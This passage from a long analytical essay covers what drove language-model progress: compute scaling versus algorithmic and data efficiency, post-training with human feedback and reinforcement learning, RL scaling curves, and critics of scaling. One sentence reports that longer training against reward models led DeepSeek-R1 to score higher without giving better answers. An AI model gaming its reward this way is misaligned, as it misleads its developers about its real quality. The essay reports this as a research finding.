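On a logarithmic scale, better methods and data account for 57 percent of this 120-fold saving and cheaper hardware for 43 percent. The dollar figures are illustrative, and the split depends on the assumed hardware price.

GPT-2 used about 190 times as much compute as the starting point in this experiment, by Epoch AI's estimate, so the gain at its real size could be quite different. At Ho and colleagues' rate, better methods alone would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 500 in six years. Some of the newer components mainly keep large training runs stable, so tests on small models understate their value. Careful data filtering may instead help small models more, because they have little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large model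 may do better with more text of lower average quality.

Patel and his co-author think work on model design mattered mainly because it made much larger training runs possible, which a compute-equivalent gain doesn't measure. FlashAttention, for example, saves time and money by calculating attention faster, but it leaves the number of operations unchanged and so has no effect on a measure that counts only FLOP.

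### Scale at the frontier, technique below it

Small experiments leave open how much compute mattered in the models that people actually use. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and adjusted them so that guessing counts as zero. Their statistical model is

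log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds of a score y are ln(y/(1 − y)). With ten times the compute, a model that scored 30 percent would score about 49 percent. The period term reflects methods that spread through the field, and the developer term reflects what a company does better than others. The remainder is specific to one model.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 percent of the variation in scores. It explains much more of the improvement at the frontier, which the researchers measure from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5:

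| Source of improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Features of the particular model | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. Shared algorithmic progress over the period had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute, while the compute used for the leading model grew about 5,000-fold.

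The growth in compute is probably overstated. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for GPT-4.5, and the researchers used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run on its list by July 2025. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, compute contributed at most 2.2 instead of 2.9, and the odd model-specific penalty shrinks from 1.3 to 0.6. Compute would still be the largest contributor. The researchers also repeated the analysis without estimates from that outside source and again found that scale dominated.

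A bigger weakness is that the estimated effect of compute depends on which models are included. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by only 0.47, and shared progress has the same effect as using about 50 times the compute. With this coefficient and the lower compute figure, scale would explain about half of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. These estimates are less certain because the sample is smaller, but they suggest that 80 to 90 percent is too high. Whitfill's objection applies here too, because developers with better methods may choose different amounts of compute.

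Technique mattered more for smaller models. Among major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15 percent fell 50-fold, with shared progress and the developers' own methods contributing about equally. With smaller developers included, the drop was almost 8,000-fold. Microsoft's models were about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

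Some of this efficiency may come from larger models. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the usual compute figures leave out the compute used to train the large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which learned from the outputs of Google's BERT and kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute.

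### Why the yearly estimates differ

Newer estimates based on benchmarks tend to be much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), led by Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 study of language models, combines many benchmarks into one scale of capability. Its main estimate is a sixfold gain a year. Epoch AI reports that Aaron Scher of the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which studies AI policy, reached a median of 16-fold and a best guess of 20-fold.

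| Estimate | Basis | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small models, easy benchmarks, 2019–2025 | 1.6 |
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolated experiments, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on old test texts, 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress on MMLU-Pro, 2023–2024 | About 3.4 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmarks | 6 (2 to 50) |
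| Scher | Matching earlier capabilities | 20 (2 to 200) |

The estimates vary partly because the researchers measured different things. Loss on old Wikipedia articles improves mainly through better pretraining. Benchmark scores also rise when developers choose data that resembles the test or train models to follow instructions. Estimates based on benchmarks therefore include some of the gains from post-training but usually don't count all of the compute it used.

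Another reason is that few models allow a clean comparison. Ho's 2025 paper and Scher both looked for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute, and an unrepresentative pair can produce an absurd result. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to an annual gain of 5¹², or about 244 million. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also had too few starting models of different sizes to test whether the gains depend on scale.

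Close agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, lists three estimates that imply similar halving times: 8 months from Ho and colleagues' result, 6 months from a guess by Dario Amodei, and 7½ months from a calculation based on the falling price of using open models. The last concerns the cost of running models, so it can't confirm the rate for training them.

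An Epoch AI writer, giving a personal view and not the institute's, guesses that efficiency gains are about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times. The same article gives a good reason to doubt a rate that high. At tenfold a year, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are fairly similar. A direct comparison of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 implies a lower gain of 2 to 5 times a year, since gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute and does much better on MMLU.

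### If compute grows more slowly

The different accounts of past progress lead to different forecasts. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer's effective compute as the product of spending, hardware efficiency and the efficiency of methods and data. If spending stops growing, the other two can still improve, but methods will improve more slowly if they depend on scale.

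Forethought used an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, which extrapolated further and gave a 21,400-fold total gain in efficiency from 2017 to 2025, a doubling every 7 months. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout, the gain would have been 155-fold, a doubling every 13 months. The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow tenfold under three assumptions if training compute stopped growing.

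| Assumption about methods | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|
| Efficiency doubles every 8 months, whatever the scale | 27 months |
| Efficiency doubles every 13 months at fixed compute | 43 months |
| Gains continue only at the rate of scale-independent improvements since 2017 | About 14 years |

For comparison, if compute grows 4.1-fold a year and efficiency doubles every 8 months, a tenfold increase in the two combined takes about 11 months. The 14-year figure assumes that nobody finds another improvement like the transformer. The 13-month doubling time depends almost entirely on that invention, so it is a poor guide to a period without a comparable one.

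Limits on compute could also make new methods harder to find. At small scale, a method like the transformer may look only slightly better than a well-tuned rival, so researchers might abandon it. But Forethought also raises the possibility that today's large budgets have opened up methods nobody has explored yet. Researchers could then keep finding big gains after compute stops growing.

The answer also affects how well a legal cap on training compute would work. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year regardless of scale, then after two years developers could build systems under the cap that would have needed nine times as much compute when the cap began. Forethought argues that if most gains depend on scale, a cap would stay effective for longer and governments would have less reason to restrict research as well.

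Mertens and colleagues expect progress at the frontier to slow significantly if compute growth does. If progress came largely from better data, the outlook depends on how much useful text is left. Most of the collections in the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment are better selections from the same scrape of the web, and developers can filter a fixed supply only so far. Text written by models might extend that supply, but the experiment didn't test this. A forum post that shares Beren's essay, *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, predicts a slowdown in 2028–2031, when it expects developers to run out of data and have to wait for new chip factories.

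The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. Epoch AI's article cites some evidence against a strict dependence on compute, since capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. Its writer thinks better data is the more likely explanation. New training methods may also have helped, because developers have shifted much of their effort to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. None of these estimates measures the effects of that shift well.

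## Training methods after pretraining: reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers began to rely on post-training well before reasoning models existed. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, but by 2022 OpenAI's customers were asking GPT-3 to answer questions, rewrite paragraphs and summarise documents. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models trained to follow such instructions.

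### Learning from human feedback

OpenAI hired 40 contractors and used their work in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This is instruction tuning.
2. Contractors ranked alternative answers to 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer.
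3. The model wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning (RL) made high-scoring answers more likely.

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

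This is a problem for the capability claim, because a low loss on web pages evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will do what it is asked. By Kaplan's law for model size, the small model should have started with a loss about 45 percent higher than GPT-3's, but people found the small model more useful.

GPT-3 could already follow instructions to some extent, though. Raters preferred the full-size InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, but 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. InstructGPT's training also made the model worse at several reading tests and at translating French into English. Mixing some ordinary pretraining into the last step reduced these losses.

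The choice of data mattered too. The researchers compared several models with a version of GPT-3 trained only on the contractors' demonstrations. InstructGPT beat that version 73 percent of the time. Versions of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks, beat it less than a third of the time.

### Rewards for correct answers

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought, or series of intermediate steps, before it answers. OpenAI used RL to improve these chains. The announcement compares o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model that answered without such a chain:

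| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| Codeforces, programming contests | 11th percentile | 89th percentile |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 88.0% | 90.8% |

o1's gains over GPT-4o are large on problems that take many steps but small on MMLU, where GPT-4o had little room to improve. On some writing tasks, people didn't prefer an early version of o1 to GPT-4o.

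Using more compute on each question also helped. On AIME, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt each and 83 percent when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers. It reached 93 percent when a trained scoring function chose among 1,000 answers. OpenAI did not reveal in the announcement which problems it trained o1 on, how it calculated the rewards or how much compute it used.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method in January 2025, with far more detail. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model that had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They gave it problems in maths, coding and logic whose answers a program could check, and no examples of human reasoning. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. An answer earned a reward for being correct and another for keeping the reasoning and the final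 answer in separate, labelled parts. The training program then compared each answer's reward, r, with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, ignoring format. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

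If all 16 answers are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model with a 15.6 percent chance of solving a problem would get all 16 wrong about 7 percent of the time, while a model with a 0.1 percent chance would do so 98 percent of the time. So this kind of training needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. Guo and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3-Base had seen a lot of mathematics and code in pretraining, which let it produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Some of the web pages in its pretraining data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and it may also have learned from those.

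The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote about 5.3 million answers during training. Its score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, or 86.7 percent with a majority vote. Its answers became longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. After 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens, and the model's accuracy and answer length both jumped. Part of the improvement therefore depended on using more compute for each answer.

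R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added examples of good answers and reward models for helpfulness and safety. This raised the AIME score only from 77.9 to 79.8 percent, but the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 24.7 to 87.6. They used these reward models only in the last 400 steps, because longer training with them taught the model to get high scores without giving better answers. They also did little RL on software engineering, where checking an answer takes a long time, and R1 was not much better at it than DeepSeek-V3. They call scaling up RL an open challenge for tasks such as writing, where answers can't be checked reliably.

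### What the gains are worth in compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much extra pretraining would match the improvements from a range of techniques that developers apply after pretraining. It expressed these benefits as compute-equivalent gains.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer |
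|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
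| Training on cleaned scientific text, plus majority voting | Over 2,000 on two maths tests | 10% | Over 64 times |

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and the training usually cost less than 1 percent as much as the original run. But a gain of 3,900 at following instructions is worth far less than 3,900 times as much pretraining, which would improve almost everything the model does. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and most of their figures are lower bounds taken from other people's results. Some of the techniques work only with large models.

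The survey came out before o1. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new post-training methods let reasoning models reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. The estimate is rough, relies on limited data, and varies by benchmark.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released two models in 2025 that seem to put the methods in direct competition. GPT-4.5, released in February, came mainly from a larger pretraining run. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to spread the training over several clusters because no single one was large enough. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's input as for GPT-4o's, and 10 times as much for its output.

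The blogger tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* related benchmark scores to compute for eight of Meta's Llama 3 models and used that relationship to extrapolate from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 did as well as the trend implied, or slightly better, so the extra pretraining seems to have had the expected effect. But that was not good enough for the market. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model.

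GPT-5 followed in August and outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. To illustrate why, Epoch AI supposes that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, spending the same $2 million on post-training could bring a model that cost only $20 million to pretrain up to GPT-4.5's level.

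This looks like a win for method over scale, but the comparison is far from clean:

- OpenAI has published no training compute for either model, so the ranking relies on outside estimates.
- The estimates cover only the final training runs. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and some of that paid for the experiments behind GPT-5.
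- A large model may have written some of the training data for a smaller one, in which case it is unclear whose compute to count.
- GPT-5 can reason at length before it answers, so some of its advantage comes from compute that OpenAI spends after training.
- OpenAI was short of time. Epoch AI thinks that applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too many experiments and too much new training data.

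For the scaling hypothesis, the obvious comparison is between GPT-5 and a model of GPT-4.5's size with GPT-5's post-training. OpenAI never released such a model, so GPT-5's success doesn't show that it would have been no better. Epoch AI expected GPT-5's saving in training compute to be temporary and forecast that GPT-6 would use more than GPT-4.5. Checking that forecast would require a training-compute figure for GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI began to release in September 2026.

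### Does reinforcement learning follow a scaling law?

Some people conclude from these models that pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains and that a change of method restarted progress. Sutskever's chronology fits this view, since it ends the age of scaling in 2025. Amodei instead sees RL as a continuation of earlier scaling, because his original list of what matters already allowed for any objective that can keep scaling. He told Patel in February 2026 that RL shows the same log-linear scaling as pretraining, with about the same gain from each doubling of compute.

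Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested whether the results of RL are predictable. They used more than 400,000 hours of processor time, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems, and measured how often it solved 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

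R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For one version of their best recipe, B was about 2, which gives these values:

| RL compute, relative to C_mid | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| One ninth | 1% |
| One third | 10% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 9 | 99% |

In the middle of the curve, each tripling of compute adds 40 percentage points, as Amodei's description implies, but the tripling after that adds only 9. A developer who has measured only the middle can't tell a straight line from an S-curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both to RL runs, and both matched the data almost perfectly. It notes that several groups, including Meta in 2026, use the straight-line (log-linear) form because few runs last long enough to reach the plateau.

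The forecasts worked well over a short range. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run and correctly predicted the result at 100,000 hours. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* also found forecasts reliable up to about twice the compute in maths, but less so in coding and planning. This is a much weaker test than the one pretraining passed when GPT-3 extended the loss curve by two orders of magnitude.

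Khatri and colleagues also found that the ceiling depends on the training method. In one comparison, calculating the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. If those estimates are right, no amount of extra compute would have brought the less precise version to 61 percent, so the compute-equivalent gain is undefined. Many other changes helped the model reach its ceiling sooner without raising it much. Some methods that did better in short runs did worse in long ones, so a developer who compared methods only at small scale could have chosen the wrong one.

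Scale also raised the performance ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute, and allowing longer answers slowed early progress but improved the final result. Each curve describes one model trained repeatedly on one set of problems. The ceiling therefore applies to that combination of model and problems, and a developer might raise it with a larger model or a wider range of problems.

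These experiments support Amodei's claim about the shape of the curve over a limited range. They also support the claim that method matters, because performance levels off too early with a poor recipe. Khatri and colleagues saw improvement on a separate maths competition, but the experiments can't establish whether practice on maths problems makes a model better at unrelated work.

### The cost of the next tenfold increase

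Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) compares two similarly shaped curves from OpenAI's announcement of o1, one plotting AIME score against RL compute and the other against inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but each axis seemed to cover a hundredfold increase. Over that range, the score rose from about 20 to 80 percent with more inference compute, but only from about 33 to 66 percent with more RL compute. At that rate, raising the score from 20 to 80 percent would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

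A chart for o3, o1's successor, showed a similar result, with 10,000 times more RL compute raising the score on a version of AIME from about 26 to 88 percent. Ord combined this with estimates that increasing inference compute a thousandfold helps about as much as increasing pretraining compute a hundredfold. He estimated that matching the gain from a whole GPT generation would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

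Part of the reason is that RL gives the model little information. Marking a 10,000-token answer right or wrong provides at most 1 bit. GPT-3's loss was about 2.5 bits per token, so 10,000 tokens of ordinary text contained about 25,000 bits it had failed to predict. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of RL than per hour of pretraining. But the number of bits is a poor guide to their value, because most of the bits in ordinary text concern names and word choices, while the single bit from RL may show the model which line of reasoning works.

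RL added little to total training compute at first because developers used so little of it. Khatri and colleagues report that R1-Zero's RL took 3.75 percent as much compute as its pretraining. The table shows how total compute grows as the RL share rises and pretraining compute stays fixed.

| RL compute, relative to pretraining | Increase in total training compute from ten times more RL |
|---|---|
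| 1% | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

A chart xAI showed at Grok 4's launch in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached the third row. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind, and that the period of cheap RL scaling was almost over. That left inference compute, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model. In an early comparison, he found that most of the gain from turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model came from chains of thought about 30 times longer.

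Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL helps largely by letting models use longer answers well, but argues that Ord's estimates are too pessimistic. Ord read his slopes from a few points on unlabelled charts. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was such a small share of training costs. The best recipe in the study by Khatri and colleagues had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1, although it was tested at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

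Inference also gets cheaper. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million to solve the same share. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that inference costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year, but warns that small models trained to imitate large ones may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

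The two sides disagree even more about how RL compares with pretraining. In its 2025 article, Epoch AI wrote that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Ord's estimates imply that tripling RL compute is worth only about as much as a 1.4-fold increase in pretraining compute. The gap may come from what each side measured, since Epoch AI's estimate depends on benchmarks where reasoning helps, while Ord tried to estimate general improvement. Ord's figure also relies on a chain of rough conversions, so an error in any of them carries through to the millionfold result. His warning that RL gets expensive once it matches pretraining holds even if his slopes are wrong, because it depends only on the arithmetic in the table.

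### Faster progress after 2024

If a change of method restarted progress, overall measures of capability should show it. Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A second measure, from the research organisation METR, is the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, judged by how long they would take a skilled person. Its growth sped up by 40 percent in October 2024.

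Epoch AI also tested whether four measures of progress had followed a steady trend since 2023. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without long reasoning.

The estimated break in the index came five months before the first reasoning model. A break in such noisy data is hard to date exactly, but better training data or other methods could have started the acceleration. The comparison with non-reasoning models is also unfair, because those models would probably have improved more slowly anyway once developers moved their best people and most of their effort to reasoning. Maths and coding problems are easy to check, which suits them to both RL and benchmarks,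 so the index may have risen faster than usefulness in fields where answers can't be checked automatically.

Scaling up pretraining alone does not explain the acceleration well. Epoch AI reports that most of the leading models released in the two and a half years between GPT-4 and September 2025 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. RL compute, however, was growing very quickly. OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1, and o3 scored 147.1 on the index, compared with 142.7 for o1. That gain of 4.4 points in four months is close to the pace of the new trend, though OpenAI may have changed other things as well.

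Whether this counts as scaling depends on which models are compared. The move from GPT-4o to o1 required a new training method, so it was algorithmic progress under the definition of pure scale. The move from o1 to o3 seems to have largely scaled up that existing method. Ord takes a similar middle position when he writes that RL "allowed the scaling era to continue even after pre-training scaling had stalled". But GPT-4.5's results suggest that pretraining still worked, though it had become poor value compared with RL.

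Most developers keep secret the figures needed to divide the credit more exactly among pretraining, RL and inference. DeepSeek published the compute for R1-Zero, and xAI at least showed a chart for Grok 4, but OpenAI did not give the amounts for o1, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Amodei said in 2026 that RL scales log-linearly, which describes how performance responds to more training. To attribute the progress of Anthropic's models, an outsider would also need to know how much compute the company uses for each of the three.

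## Is scale enough? Objections and replies

Outsiders can't say exactly how much past progress came from scale, but they can still debate whether more scale would be enough to reach human-level AI. Most critics who doubt it would be enough accept that loss falls as models grow. They disagree about what would still be missing, and several made predictions that have since been tested on later models.

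### Fluency and reasoning

The blogger nostalgebraist made one of the most careful early cases against the claim. In a draft that argues from long use of the GPT models, nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, split the argument for scaling into four steps:

1. Loss will keep falling with more compute and data.
2. It could fall all the way to the entropy of text.
3. A model that reached that limit would have a large share of human abilities.
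4. Each affordable increase in scale makes models noticeably smarter.

The post accepts the first three steps and rejects the fourth. The abilities people care about might all appear only when the loss is very close to the entropy, closer than any affordable model would get. Supporters answered that GPT-3 was already smarter than GPT-2, but nost thought the evidence for this was poor. On most tasks, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained on each task. Either prompting failed to bring out most of GPT-3's abilities, or the extra size had added little.

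A prompt also tests whether the model can work out which task the user wants. Another blogger, janus, found that when GPT-3 failed to translate French without examples, it often hadn't attempted a translation and might just repeat the French sentence. Examples helped mainly by indicating the task to a model that could already translate competently. In a reply to nost, janus reported that GPT-3 sorted five numbers correctly 28 percent of the time after a plain description of the task, 50 percent after ten examples, and 76 percent when the prompt looked like documentation for Python code. That last prompt contained no examples, so GPT-3 already had much of the ability and ordinary prompts failed to bring it out.

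The post's criticism of benchmarks has held up well, but its forecasts have done worse. It predicted that larger models would automate routine language work but wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. Models' results in mathematics have since shown that it was wrong about their reasoning. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the best score was about 5 percent in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The following month, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can check, though OpenAI says the others could contain errors.

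But nost's forecast was about larger language models, and these systems also use RL and long chains of reasoning. In a comment under the post, nost described thinking as a game between a "babbler" that produces plausible arguments and a "critic" that rejects most of them, and compared GPT to the babbler. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned through RL to check its own work and try again. If the comparison is right, RL supplied something that a larger language model might still have lacked. Branwen, arguing for scaling in 2022, guessed that automated theorem proving might be near a sudden breakthrough, but he also expected this to depend on step-by-step reasoning and search as well as more compute.

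Gary Marcus, who had criticized GPT-2, made bolder claims in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He repeated that predicting words isn't comprehension, and added that scaling had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Evidence against this came within a month, when DeepMind published Chinchilla, which clearly beat Gopher on exam questions with no more compute. Marcus had a stronger case on truthfulness, which improved in InstructGPT through human feedback rather than size.

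Marcus proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, the rule-based processing that ordinary software uses. He pointed to a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time, where a purely symbolic program beat the best neural networks by a score of 3 to 1. Developers have since adopted part of his proposal. Models call calculators and run code, and programs check their answers during RL. In *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Dubach (2026) takes such tool use as a sign that brute-force scaling may be ending. But the neural network still chooses what to try, usually by reasoning in ordinary text. Marcus was right that symbolic tools would help, but they have a smaller role than he wanted.

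In a newsletter, Marcus passed on an estimate that mastering the BIG-bench tasks by scaling would take over a quarter of the electricity that the United States used in 2022, or roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours. Colossus 2, which Epoch AI ranks as the largest AI data centre in operation, would use about 8 terawatt-hours in a year at full power. Yet in June 2024, before Colossus 2 existed, Anthropic reported a score of 93.1 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the most difficult tasks. The estimate may have been right about enlarging the models of 2022, but developers could also use other methods.

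The same newsletter suggested that some tasks might not scale at all. It cited a study of implied meaning by Laura Ruis and colleagues, which tested whether models understand, for example, that "I wore gloves" means no when it answers "Did you leave fingerprints?" In the final version of their paper, they found that most kinds of model did little better than guessing, but models with a certain type of instruction tuning did much better.

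Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that his 2022 essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. That claim is easier to defend than the one he made at the time, that deep learning might already be running into its limits.

### Learning from people or from experience

Rich Sutton's objection would apply even to a model that reasoned perfectly about text. In 2025 he told Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what happens when it acts. An animal is surprised by a wrong prediction and adjusts, but a language model in use doesn't change its parameters, however the user responds. Text also doesn't show which of two replies would have worked better, so Sutton thinks the model has no "ground truth" to test its knowledge against. He doesn't consider next-token prediction a goal, because predicting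 a token doesn't change the world.

Sutton therefore expects language models to become another example of "The Bitter Lesson". These models use enormous amounts of compute but also depend on human knowledge, and he thinks systems that gather their own data will overtake them. Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add experience later. Sutton agreed that this is possible in principle, but said that researchers who start from human knowledge have always become locked into it.

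DeepSeek-R1-Zero is good evidence against Sutton on this point. Its rewards for correct answers were a form of ground truth, and it could earn them only because of what it had learned in pretraining. Later, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors that learn the way Sutton wants.

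Sutton's answer to the successes in mathematics is that finding a proof is computation, much like planning, whereas an agent can discover how the physical world responds only by acting in it. R1-Zero's results don't address that point, because its problems came with answers that a program could check.

One reply to the comparison with animals is Dario Amodei's view that pretraining lies between evolution and a person's own learning. He also told Patel that learning from a long prompt falls between long-term and short-term human learning, since a model that reads a million tokens about a job can adapt to it without changing its parameters. Patel asked why, in that case, companies build RL exercises to teach models particular office programs. Amodei replied that the purpose is broad training, as it was with GPT-2's web pages. He said gains on tasks with checkable answers already carry over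 to other tasks, but gave no figures. He was still unsure about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

His comparison explains why needing trillions of tokens doesn't rule the method out, but it doesn't show that pretraining supplies everything evolution did. A long prompt also isn't a full substitute for continual learning, because the model loses what it learned from the prompt unless someone saves it and supplies it again.

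Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. The lab aims to build a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence, a more generous view than the "dead end" in Patel's title. Nobody has yet shown that learning purely from experience can produce anything as broadly capable as a language model.

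Yann LeCun shares much of Sutton's view. In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), he still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. One of his older arguments concerns errors. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

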